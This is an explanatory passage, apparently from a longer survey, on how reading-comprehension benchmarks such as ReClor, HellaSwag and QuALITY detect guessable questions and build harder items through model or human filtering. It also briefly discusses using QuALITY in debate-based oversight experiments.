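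The study also gives a reason to distrust some of the earlier falls in accuracy, which may partly reflect a shift in how the models answer rather than a loss of the information they need. Damaged text often pushed a model towards giving one answer to nearly everything. When the nouns were removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of them, compared with 52 percent when the items were intact. It kept 22 percent of its lead over chance by raw accuracy, but 49 percent after a correction for this bias.

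Adding nonsense to a prompt now has little effect on average scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points. Results on individual questions were less stable. Mistral Large 3 lost only three points overall on a set of hard science questions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of them and rose on others. The models were more stable when they could reason before answering. This test was easier than the one BERT failed, because the questions had no passages and the made-up words did not repeat the distractors.

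Plausible text could still mislead GPT-4. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four plausible but misleading paragraphs to questions that require combining facts, and GPT-4's F1 score dropped by 14 points.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) has the nearest recent equivalent of AdvRACE's new distractors. It replaced the distractors in 197 legal questions with correct answers to other questions in the same specialism. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79.2 to 74.6 percent, whereas RoBERTa lost 35 points on AdvRACE. The legal distractors did not come from a passage the model was given, so they were much less likely to mislead a model that chooses answers by matching words. AdvRACE's data are public, so someone could run a current model on the questions with extracted distractors and ask expert readers to check each answer marked wrong.

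## ReClor: using models to find questions that can be guessed

RoBERTa got 40 percent of RACE's questions right from the options alone, but that average doesn't show which questions can be guessed. To find such questions in *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained models on the options without the passages or stems. They put every test question that a model could reliably guess into an EASY set and the rest into a HARD set.

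### Questions from law and business school exams

ReClor has 6,138 questions, each with its own short passage. About 91 percent come from the LSAT and the GMAT, the American admission exams for law and business schools, and the rest from practice exams. Yu and his colleagues wanted questions that require logical reasoning, which they thought crowd workers would struggle to write.

In one passage, drivers who choose to use headlights all the time have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only in poor visibility, yet laws that make everyone use them all the time do not reduce collisions. The question asks what would best explain this, and the correct answer is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to. Two of the distractors are that a quarter of drivers use headlights in good daytime weather and that the law would not be hard to enforce. Both could be true,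 but they wouldn't explain why the laws fail to reduce collisions.

ReClor's passages average 74 words, compared with 322 in RACE, and nearly every sentence matters. The options average 21 words, compared with five in RACE, which leaves more room for accidental clues. The exam questions had five options, but the researchers deleted one distractor at random from each to stay within fair-use rules. This raised the score for blind guessing from 20 to 25 percent and must sometimes have removed the distractor most likely to mislead a careless reader.

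Counting words gave only weak clues to the correct answers. Correct options in the training questions were about one word longer than wrong ones on average. The word "motive" appeared 23 times, 15 of them in correct options, but with so many words to check, a few would stand out by chance.

### Sorting the test questions

The researchers therefore used models to find the clues:

1. They trained five models (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) on the options of the training questions.
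2. They trained each model four times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.
3. They ran every trained model on the options of the 1,000 test questions, and counted a question as guessable by a model only if all four runs got it right.
4. They put a question into EASY if at least one of the five models could guess it.

The third step corrects for lucky guesses. A blind guesser has a 0.25⁴, or 0.39 percent, chance of getting a given question right four times in a row, which is about four questions in 1,000. Across five models, luck alone would put about 19 questions into EASY.

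This assumes that the four runs guess independently, although they share a model and its training data. If all four had the same useless preference, such as always choosing the longest option, they would all be right whenever the key happened to be the longest. The counts suggest that this was rare. BERT averaged 43.2 percent when given only the options, which under the all-or-nothing formula means that it knew 24 percent of the questions and guessed the rest. It got 234 questions right in all four runs, which is close to that 24 percent.

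Each model could guess 200 to 245 questions, but between them they could guess 440, so different models had picked up different clues. The 560 questions in HARD are those that these five models could not reliably guess. A sixth model would probably have moved some of them into EASY, and a later model might still guess some.

### Scores on EASY and HARD

| Test-taker | All (%) | EASY (%) | HARD (%) |
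|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large), options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa (large), question and options | 45.8 | 72.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT, everything | 45.4 | 73.0 | 23.8 |
| RoBERTa (large), everything | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa (large), everything, trained on RACE first | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

GPT scored 45.4 percent overall, but no better than chance on HARD. It had apparently learned to use the options and almost nothing else. Giving RoBERTa the passage and question as well as the options raised its score by only six points on EASY, but by 17.5 points on HARD. Training it on RACE first added another 14 points on HARD and only three on EASY, so it had learned something more useful from RACE than how to guess.

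The question by itself helped little, because many stems are stock phrases, such as which option most strengthens the argument.

The human comparison is small. Ten students answered ten questions each, and their percentages correspond to 24 correct out of 42 EASY questions and 39 out of 58 HARD ones. The difference is about one standard error, but the results give no sign that people find the HARD questions harder.

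The way the researchers chose the HARD questions also makes the models' scores on them look worse. Questions with a clue to the correct answer in the options usually went into EASY, so the clues left in HARD point to wrong answers more often than they otherwise would. A model that gives these clues any weight scores lower. The large version of BERT scored 21.3 percent on HARD when given only the options, slightly below chance.

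ReClor is still in use. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes it as a test of general reasoning.

### Sorting by simple rules

In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues divided the questions in twelve reading tests into easy and hard. A question was easy if a model could answer it from its first two words, or if the answer lay in the sentence of the passage that shared the most words with the question. Every other question was hard. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, and the model answered correctly given only the word "When", because it could look for a date.

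The model's score on RACE fell from 42.7 percent on all the questions to 23.5 percent on the hard ones. On MCTest it fell from 34.3 to 4.3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Difficulty alone can't explain a score that low. The model scored almost the same on MCTest with two words of the question as with all of it, so it was probably choosing mostly the same options both times. Removing the questions it got right from two words left mostly questions it also got wrong when given the full question.

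The researchers also read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each test, without knowing which were which. In ten of the twelve tests, the hard questions more often required background knowledge, and in ten they more often required combining sentences. But in one set of school science questions, nine of the 30 hard questions had no answer in the passage, compared with one of the easy ones. A second science set had many unanswerable questions of both kinds, while RACE and MCTest had none. The researchers advised test makers to keep the two rules in mind while collecting questions. They warned against turning the hard questions into a new test, because it could have new biases.

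### The effective number of options

ReClor's method gives a yes or no for each question, but a reader without the passage may be able to rule out only some of the options. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, measured this partial knowledge. They trained a model called ELECTRA on questions and options without the passages. For each question it gives every option a probability *p*, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

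*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The *effective number of options* is 2 to the power of *H*. Suppose the model assigns the four options probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Each of the first two contributes 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = −0.5 to the sum, and the other two contribute nothing. The sum is −1, so its negative, *H*, is 1. Since 2¹ = 2, the model is in effect choosing between two options.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Effective number of options |
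|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

One question from RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE, asks for the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader who rules out David and has no other clue has three effective options.

When a model is nearly certain of an answer without the passage, people can usually guess it too. Three graduate students who tried questions from RACE++ without the passages got 92 percent right on the 100 questions with the fewest effective options and 32 percent on the 100 with the most. In the *STARC* experiments, the questions people guessed correctly overlapped with those RoBERTa guessed correctly no more than chance would predict. The two results are compatible, because Liusie and his colleagues tested only the extremes of a set of more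 than 5,000 questions.

Low entropy shows only that the model is confident, and it may be confident in a wrong answer. The researchers therefore also calculated how far the entropy falls when a model gets the passage. If it falls from 1 to 0, the passage supplied one bit of information. The passage raised the students' scores by about 70 percentage points on the 50 questions where the entropy fell most, and by about 25 points on the 50 where it fell least.

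On a few questions the entropy rose, so the model was less certain with the passage than without it. The model without the passage did badly on these questions because the passage contradicted what general knowledge would suggest. These questions test reading well, but deleting every question with a low effective number of options would remove some of them.

ELECTRA's average scores without the passages were also high, at 57.3 percent on RACE++ and 51.8 percent on ReClor's validation questions, compared with 85.0 and 69.8 percent with the passages. On Cosmos QA, whose questions are about everyday situations, it scored 68.5 percent without the passages. A version trained only on RACE++ without passages scored 54.0 percent on Cosmos QA, so it had learned more than the habits of RACE's writers.

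### Scoring the distractors

A question with few effective options needs better distractors, and a test maker then needs a way to compare them. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, calculated three scores:

- *Incorrectness* checks that a distractor is really wrong. A model reads the passage and estimates the probability that the option is correct, without comparing it with the others. The distractor passes if this probability is below a threshold that the test maker chooses.
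- *Plausibility* is the total probability that a model with the passage gives to the distractors. If it gives the key 0.7, the plausibility is 0.3. The researchers' formula subtracts the highest probability from 1, which comes to the same thing whenever the model prefers the key.
- *Diversity* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of distractors, as judged by a model that compares answers. If three distractors have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the diversity is 0.6. A test-taker can reject two distractors at once if they mean the same thing.

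The researchers compared the model's plausibility scores with real candidates' answers to 448 questions from Cambridge English exams. Within a question, the rank correlation between the model's scores for the distractors and the candidates' choices was only 0.25. Across questions, the correlation for the distractors as a group was 0.22. The scores might help a test maker decide which questions to look at first, but the correlations are too weak for them to replace trying the questions on people.

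They also asked ChatGPT to make RACE++'s distractors more plausible. Accuracy then fell from 57.0 to 39.3 percent for a model without the passages and from 85.0 to 74.6 percent for a model with them. The advantage of having the passage grew from 28 to 35 points, which is an improvement if the new distractors are all wrong answers. Some may be correct, which would also explain part of the drop for the model with the passages. A model trained on the new distractors might find new clues in them, as RoBERTa did with AdvRACE.

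### Adversarial filtering as a loop

A test maker can also let a model choose the distractors. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this form of adversarial filtering for questions about what happens next in a video, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, improved it. Each item gives the start of a description and four endings, one of which is the real one. The rest come from a language model:

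1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each item.
2. The researchers split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
3. They train a second model, the *adversary*, on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, they replace the wrong endings that the adversary spots easily with others from the supply.
5. They split the items again, train a fresh adversary and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
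6. People check the results and remove wrong endings that could pass as right.

SWAG's adversary combined four simple models that looked at style, such as the length of an ending or its most common words. Repeated filtering lowered their accuracy from 60 percent to nearly chance. Within months, BERT scored 86.7 percent, close to the human score of 88. It still scored 74.8 percent without the start of the description, so the endings must have contained clues to the answer. The filter had removed only the traces of machine writing that its weak adversary could detect.

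HellaSwag used a better model, GPT, to write the wrong endings, and a better adversary, the large version of BERT. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of instructions. In one item about driving, a wrong ending is to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. BERT scored 47.3 percent on the finished test, and people scored 95.6 percent.

That human score came from later filtering, not from the loop. After the loop had finished with the video captions, BERT scored 25.5 percent and people only 60, evidently because many of the endings that fooled BERT were reasonable. The researchers raised the human score to 94 percent by having crowd workers rate the endings over several rounds, replacing those that seemed realistic and keeping the 25,000 best items. Even so, a later audit found many writing faults in HellaSwag.

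### Writing questions until a model fails

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built a system like the one Richardson and colleagues had proposed for MCTest, but for questions in SQuAD's format. A crowd worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. A model answers immediately, and if its answer overlaps enough with the worker's, the worker has to try again.

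They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models:

| Model the workers had to beat | Attempts that beat it (%) | Questions other people could answer (%) | Other people's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4 | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0 | 82.6 | 73.7 |

BiDAF is older and weaker than the other two models. The researchers counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer, and they measured F1 scores only on the answerable questions. The workers also learned to avoid the passage's wording. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa.

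Some of the difficulty was specific to one training run. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a new seed, it gave exactly the right answer to 19.7 percent of the questions the original BERT had failed. The questions also soon became easier for newer models. RoBERTa, after training on SQuAD and all the new questions, scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5.

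In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) applied the method to multiple choice. They had crowd workers write 4,340 questions, half in the ordinary way and half with the aim of fooling a model called UnifiedQA.

| Result (%) | Ordinary questions | Questions written against UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 72.4 | 27.1 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6 | 67.4 |
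| People | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Valid questions | 92.0 | 88.7 |

UnifiedQA lost 45 points and the other models lost 14, less than a third as much. But people lost only three points, so the questions were harder for models in general.

### What selecting against a model does to a test

Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 sound questions. Model A gets 800 right. Model B also gets 800 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. Model C gets right every question that A does, and 50 more. If the test maker keeps only the 200 questions that A failed, A scores zero, C scores 25 percent and B scores about 80 percent. The new test ranks B far ahead of C, although C did best on the full test and B did no better than A.

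Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a model can top such a test by making different mistakes from the adversary's, without making fewer. Researchers then have a reason to build models that are unusual instead of better, for example by avoiding the adversary's training data. Bowman and Dahl add that the filter removes the questions the adversary already answers well. If the adversary handles pronouns reliably, questions about pronouns disappear, and the test no longer shows when a new model gets them wrong. They conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test.

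Filtering with a stronger model also leaves a larger share of faulty questions in the test, because even a good model fails them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions have the wrong key and the model always picks the truly correct option. If it also fails 95 of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 145 questions, of which 34 percent are faulty. If a stronger model fails only 19 of the sound questions, the filter keeps 69, of which 72 percent are faulty.

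Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for these effects with 18 adversaries and four existing tests. They used AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items and deletes the items that most classifiers get right. They then trained the models in full and tested them on the remaining items.

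Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, the test of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45 percent, where chance is 33 percent. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and almost every model ranked several places lower when it served as the adversary. The original annotators had also agreed less about the items that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries.

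These results support two parts of the objection, because the filter distorted the rankings and left a larger share of disputed items. Phang and colleagues did not examine which kinds of question the filter had removed, so they did not test Bowman and Dahl's point about losing some kinds. Both results also need qualifying. When every score lies between 35 and 45 percent, small differences will shuffle the ranking even if the filter is fair. On the two multiple-choice tests, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues also could not tell whether people disagreed about the remaining items because the items were faulty or because they were difficult.

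### Answers to the objection

Zellers and colleagues could point out that HellaSwag was not especially unfair to BERT, its adversary. BERT scored highest of the models they tested, and another model's score fell from 59 percent on SWAG to 33.3 percent on HellaSwag. The results with UnifiedQA, where the adversary's score fell much more than the others', suggest that a test can sometimes be especially unfair to its adversary.

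Using several adversaries makes a test less dependent on one model's mistakes, as Bartolo and colleagues suggest. Phang and colleagues agree that this might help, but point out that it takes more resources and would not remove the doubtful items, because every strong adversary tended to select them.

Having people check the questions is a more direct way to deal with doubtful items. In the UnifiedQA experiment, the researchers looked separately at questions on which both checkers agreed with the writer. People scored 92.0 percent on the adversarial ones and the eight other models averaged 70.5 percent, a gap of 21.5 points. On ordinary questions that passed the same check, the gap was 8.8 points. Faulty questions therefore cannot account for most of the added difficulty. But human checking cannot restore the kinds of question that the filter removed.

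Some evidence also suggests that adversarial questions cover a narrow range. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without trying to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied set of outside tests, than models trained on the ordinary questions. This is only indirect evidence about tests, because the study compared training data.

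Bowman and Dahl would rather write better questions, check them thoroughly and use many more of them, which is expensive. Telling apart models that score 98.0 and 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many questions as telling apart models at 80 and 81. They estimate that a set of 500,000 questions with ten annotators each would cost over a million dollars, even for a simple task. Adversarial methods are attractive largely because they make a small test hard enough to separate good models.

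The difficulty doesn't last. Zellers and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, without better algorithms, a model would need more than 100,000 years of training on a single graphics chip to match people on HellaSwag. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent. Zellers and colleagues had expected models to solve the test eventually, and proposed building a new one each time with the latest models as adversaries. By the arithmetic above, each new round would need more careful human checking than the one before.

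ReClor's split avoids much of the objection. Its models were given only the options, so a question could enter HARD even if a model could easily answer it with the passage. Yu and his colleagues also kept the EASY questions in the test and reported both scores. A question with the wrong key is still more likely to end up in HARD, because a model that uses a clue to pick the better option is marked wrong.

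*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) raises a similar concern about contamination. Testers sometimes delete questions that a model seems to have seen in training, and the remaining questions may not represent the original test.

Test makers can also check whether a filter has favoured or disadvantaged particular models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer. This could inflate those families' scores, so its makers compared the five families with three models from other families. They also checked whether the exact versions used for filtering outscored closely related versions. They attributed the five families' higher average to the strength of the Claude and GPT models rather than to the filter.

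Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score. Using people to filter the questions also avoids tying a test to one model. QuALITY did this with readers under time pressure.

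## QuALITY: questions that hurried readers get wrong

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used hurried human readers instead of a model to filter its questions. Some readers had 45 seconds to answer a question about a text of around 5,000 words, while others had as long as they liked. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and most of the careful ones got it right, the researchers took this to mean that skimming the text or searching for a word was not enough to answer it.

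One practical reason for not using models to screen QuALITY's questions was that most of the best models in 2021 could take in only a few hundred words at a time. They did so badly on long texts that a question writer would have learned very little from a model's failure.

### Writers who read the whole text

QuALITY has 6,737 questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of the others are articles from the magazine *Slate*. In NarrativeQA, an earlier test with long texts, the question writers saved time by working from summaries of books and film scripts, and fewer than 10 percent of their questions ask why something happened. QuALITY's writers had to read the text itself, and about a quarter of their questions ask why.

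The researchers hired 22 writers through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Half of them had taught English or literature in high school or college. Candidates first wrote ten questions in a paid trial, and the researchers checked that the answer keys were right, that each question had a single answer and that a reader had to read more than a few sentences to find it. Each text then went to two writers, who wrote ten questions each.

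One question asks how someone called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The options are that she sees it as a last chance to bond with her father, that she regrets reacting before she had watched all of it, that she is upset that it glorifies the military, and that she is frustrated by its treatment of a Mexican family. The correct answer is that she regrets reacting too soon. A reader who searches for "Chevrolet" and finds only her first reaction would probably choose a different option.

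Hurried readers failed 55 percent of the questions about Gutenberg stories, 40 percent of those about *Slate* articles and 26 percent of those about the other non-fiction. The researchers also tried transcripts of telephone conversations but stopped after 12, because the question writers found too little in everyday small talk for difficult questions.

### Forty-five seconds with the text

Five people from Mechanical Turk answered each question against the clock:

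1. The reader studies the question and its four options for as long as they like, without the text.
2. They press a button and the text appears. They have 40 seconds to skim it or use the browser's search function.
3. The text disappears, and they have five more seconds to choose an option.

Readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The researchers planted one easy question in every ten, such as who spoke a particular line, which a reader could answer by searching for the line. Readers got 83.8 percent of these right, so they were evidently trying, but they got only 48.2 percent of the writers' questions right.

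Other annotators read the text with no time limit and answered all 20 questions about it. Three people answered each training question, and five answered each development and test question. They also marked whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. The researchers kept a question if more than half of the votes, including the writer's own, went to one option and most of the annotators found the question clear and answerable. Of 7,620 questions, 88.4 percent passed.

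If two or fewer of the five hurried readers chose the key, the question went into a subset called HARD, which makes up 49.9 percent of the test. The other questions stayed in the test as EASY.

Readers see the question and options first, so the timed check catches questions whose options give away the answer and questions that repeat a distinctive word readers can search for in the text. But a person with 40 seconds can look at only a few places in a story, while a program can compare the question with every sentence. A question could therefore end up in HARD because its answer is in a single sentence that is difficult for a person to find.

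The careful readers' ratings suggest that this happened fairly often. They judged that 26.1 percent of HARD questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7 percent of EASY ones, and that nearly one HARD question in five needed only a sentence or two. The annotators often disagreed about this, so the figures are rough, but they give little sign that HARD questions depend on much more of the text than EASY ones do.

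Five readers are also too few to sort questions reliably. A question that each hurried reader has a 60 percent chance of getting right will still be labelled HARD 32 percent of the time. The label depends partly on when the researchers tested the question, because the readers improved with practice, probably by finding better ways to search. Their accuracy rose from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last. A question that 40 percent of hurried readers can answer has a 68 percent chance of being labelled HARD, but the chance falls to 35 percent if practice raises their success rate to 58 percent.

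### What the writers earned

Writers received $12.50 for each text and a bonus of $1.20 for every question that met three conditions:

- most of the careful readers chose the writer's key
- most of the careful readers found the question clear and answerable
- most of the hurried readers got it wrong.

The conditions are hard to meet together. A vague question easily fools hurried readers, but careful readers will then disagree about the answer. If the question is straightforward and factual, careful readers will agree, but hurried readers will find the answer too. On average, 4.2 questions in each set of ten earned the bonus, which brought a writer's pay to $17.54 per text, or about $21 an hour.

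Writers worked in three rounds. After each round, the researchers told them how well their questions had done, how much of the text readers had needed, and which distractors had worked. The researchers dropped two writers whose questions were too weak.

A finished question cost $9.10, including the writing and checking of questions that the researchers threw away. MCTest's questions had cost about a dollar each. Writing came to only $2.10 a question, so most of the money must have gone to the readers.

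The researchers also arranged the data so that few writers had questions in more than one of the training, development and test sets. A model that learns one writer's habits from the training questions, such as making correct answers long, therefore gains little from them on test questions by other people. The researchers did not publish the correct answers to the test questions, so anyone who wants a score has to submit answers for scoring.

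### How much a model could guess

Pang and colleagues first tried a crude version of the exact-match shortcut, choosing the option with the highest share of words that occur anywhere in the text. This scored 26.6 percent, about the same as blind guessing. It is a weak test because most ordinary words occur somewhere in a text of 5,000 words, and it doesn't use their positions. MCTest's sliding window, which looks for words close together, would have been a stronger check.

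They also trained DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, on RACE's questions and then on QuALITY's. It could not read a whole text, so a search program picked out about 300 words that seemed most relevant to the question.

| Test-taker | All questions (%) | HARD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| DeBERTaV3, question and options only | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| DeBERTaV3, with 300 words of the text | 55.4 | 46.1 |
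| People with no time limit | 93.5 | 89.1 |

The best model of the time was therefore 38 points behind people. But it scored 43.3 percent without the passage, 18 points above chance, and the excerpts added only another 12 points. By the all-or-nothing formula, it could answer 24 percent of all questions without the text, and 18 percent of the HARD ones. Its no-passage score lies between RoBERTa's on OneStopQA and on RACE, although DeBERTaV3 is a stronger model and would probably have guessed better than RoBERTa on all three tests.

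Filtering with hurried readers did keep some guessable questions out of HARD. The scores in the table imply that DeBERTaV3 got about 48 percent of EASY questions right without the text, ten points more than on HARD. ReClor's model-based filter worked better, evidently because people miss clues that a model can learn from thousands of examples.

Having mostly different people write the training and test questions did not prevent guessing either. DeBERTaV3 scored 36.5 percent without the text after training only on RACE, so some of the clues are common to both tests. Training on QuALITY as well raised this to 43.3 percent. Since few people wrote questions for both sets, most of that gain must come from habits the writers shared, perhaps because they all had the same instructions and worked for the same bonus.

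The gap between DeBERTaV3 and people is also weaker evidence about the questions than it seems, because the model saw only a small part of each text. When the researchers used the correct answer to choose the excerpts, the best model's score rose to 78.3 percent on the development set. They concluded that finding the right passage is not enough and that the questions require reasoning over the whole text. This is hard to establish from the experiment. An excerpt that resembles the correct answer makes that answer easier to recognise, which inflates the score, but it may also leave out the sentences that explain the answer.

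The human score of 93.5 percent comes from 367 questions, each of which three new people answered with no time limit. The researchers scored the majority answer, so a single reader would probably do a little worse. The majority disagreed with the key on about 11 percent of HARD questions and 3 percent of EASY ones. Some of these disagreements must be the readers' mistakes, but selecting questions that people get wrong also tends to collect questions with doubtful keys, as selecting against a model does.

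### Teaching people to write harder questions

QuALITY's rounds of feedback followed an experiment by some of the same researchers. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four ways of writing questions. All the workers read short passages and wrote two four-option questions about each, with instructions to avoid the passage's wording and make the distractors tempting to a careless reader.

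- The baseline group did nothing else.
- The justification group also explained what made each question challenging.
- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, researchers graded the questions, sent comments and kept the best 80 percent of the writers.
- The crowd-feedback group did the same, except that after the first round the best workers did the grading.

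Each group produced about 1,500 questions. The researchers then measured how far people outscored two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on the questions where every annotator agreed on the answer.

| Group | Lead over RoBERTa (points) | Lead over UnifiedQA (points) | No-passage accuracy (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 2.9 | 41.9 | $1.75 |
| Justification | 5.5 | 2.9 | 38.3 | $2.00 |
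| Crowd feedback | 9.7 | 1.4 | 43.9 | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 13.9 | 6.7 | 42.8 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback about doubled the lead over both models. Asking for justifications did not help. About half of a sample of them were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were too vague to apply to any particular question. Crowd feedback cost more than expert feedback and worked less well, probably because the workers' grades were unreliable. Researchers agreed with one another about a question's quality far more often than workers did.

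The experiment doesn't show whether feedback taught people to write better questions or just identified those who already could. Only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round, whereas the baseline group kept everyone. This may not matter to a test maker who needs good questions, but it affects what to spend money on. If the improvement came mostly from selection, a strict trial like QuALITY's could replace much of the feedback.

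Expert feedback also led to more disputed questions. Among the questions checked most thoroughly, all the annotators agreed on the answer to 71 percent in the baseline group but only 58 percent in the expert-feedback group. When the researchers included the disputed questions, the gap between UnifiedQA and people was about the same for both groups. Writers who try to be subtle also write more questions that people can't agree on, so a harder test needs more checking.

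None of the methods made the questions much harder to guess. No-passage accuracy stayed near 40 percent in every group, and options-only accuracy was about 35 percent. The keys tended to be longer than the distractors in all four groups, and a rule based only on length scored between 31 and 34 percent, almost as high as the trained options-only model. Feedback did help with a weakness also found in OneStopQA, that models can often answer without seeing the question. Given only the passage and options, RoBERTa scored 69.9 percent on the baseline questions and 52.0 percent on those from the expert group, so that group's distractors must have been harder to reject just by checking them against the passage.

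### Judges who cannot see the text

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use QuALITY to explore how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. QuALITY lets researchers imitate the difference in knowledge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a version in which both debaters read the story and the judge sees only the transcript of their argument. Researchers have to measure improvement from the judge's accuracy without any debate. With two answers to choose from, that accuracy is 50 percent if the judge picks at random, but higher if the judge can make educated guesses. By the all-or-nothing formula, a judge who guessed as well as DeBERTaV3 would know 18 percent of the HARD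 answers and get half of the rest, or about 59 percent, so a debate that raised this judge's accuracy to 60 percent would have helped very little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier QuALITY experiments in which debate could beat consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, as long as the judge could not see the story. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it, which suggests that debate helped partly because the debaters quoted the right passages. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for using a less able judge. They instead had weaker models judge difficult academic questions on which two stronger models disagreed. The judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after a standard debate, about the same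 as guessing between the two answers, and 62.1 percent of the time when the stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreement.

### Scores since 2021

Scores on QuALITY rose quickly as models learned to handle long texts. On NYU MLL's *QuALITY* leaderboard, which the researchers' laboratory at New York University last updated in September 2024, a system built on GPT-4o ranks first among the machines, with 83.1 percent on the whole test and 77.3 percent on HARD. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, is not on the leaderboard but scored higher in 2024, with 90.5 percent after one worked example, according to the company's *Claude 3 Model Card*. The smaller Sonnet scored 85.9 percent and the smallest, Haiku, 80.2 percent, so the test could still rank models of different sizes.

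Claude 3 Opus's 90.5 percent may be above the human score. Anthropic compares it with 93.5 percent, the human score on the whole test, but describes the questions as ones that hurried readers could not answer, which is true only of the HARD subset. If Anthropic used only HARD questions, the human score to compare with is 89.1 percent.

By 2026, small models had reached the level of a good system from 2023. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of compressing what a model stores about a text, using models with at most 12 billion parameters. One of these models scored 71.1 percent with the full text and 55.2 percent with only a summary about a twentieth as long. The best model of 2021 also scored 55.2 percent. Some of the small model's score with the summary must come from guessing, but we can't tell how much without its score when given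 no passage.

*PEEK* (2026), a study of how AI agents can reuse what they learn about a long text, decided against using QuALITY because its texts are short enough for a current model to read in one go and even small models score above 70 percent.

QuALITY can therefore still separate a small model from a large one, but it probably can't rank the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. They should all read at least as well as Claude 3 Opus, which scored about three points below humans, and the human score has a standard error of more than one point. Above the human score, a model can gain mainly by agreeing with doubtful answer keys. The HARD questions leave a little more room for improvement, but they also contain more of the doubtful answer keys.

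A high score could also come from memory. The test set's answer keys are still private, but those for the training and development sets have been public since 2021, and many of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s and are free to read online. A model that read a story in training may know how it ends before it sees the question, and a judge in a debate could have the same advantage. NoCha avoided this by using newly published novels.

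## NoCha: paired true and false claims about newly published novels

RACE's exams and QuALITY's stories were online years before anyone used them to test a language model, so the web pages used to train a model may include the passage, the item, or writing about either one. In the example of Nadia and the goats, a model trained on only the story could recall the missing plank but would still have to infer why the goats went hungry. A model trained on the item could recall that the answer is B. A model trained on only a review might recall that someone failed to reach an island, and little else.

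### How exposure changes a score

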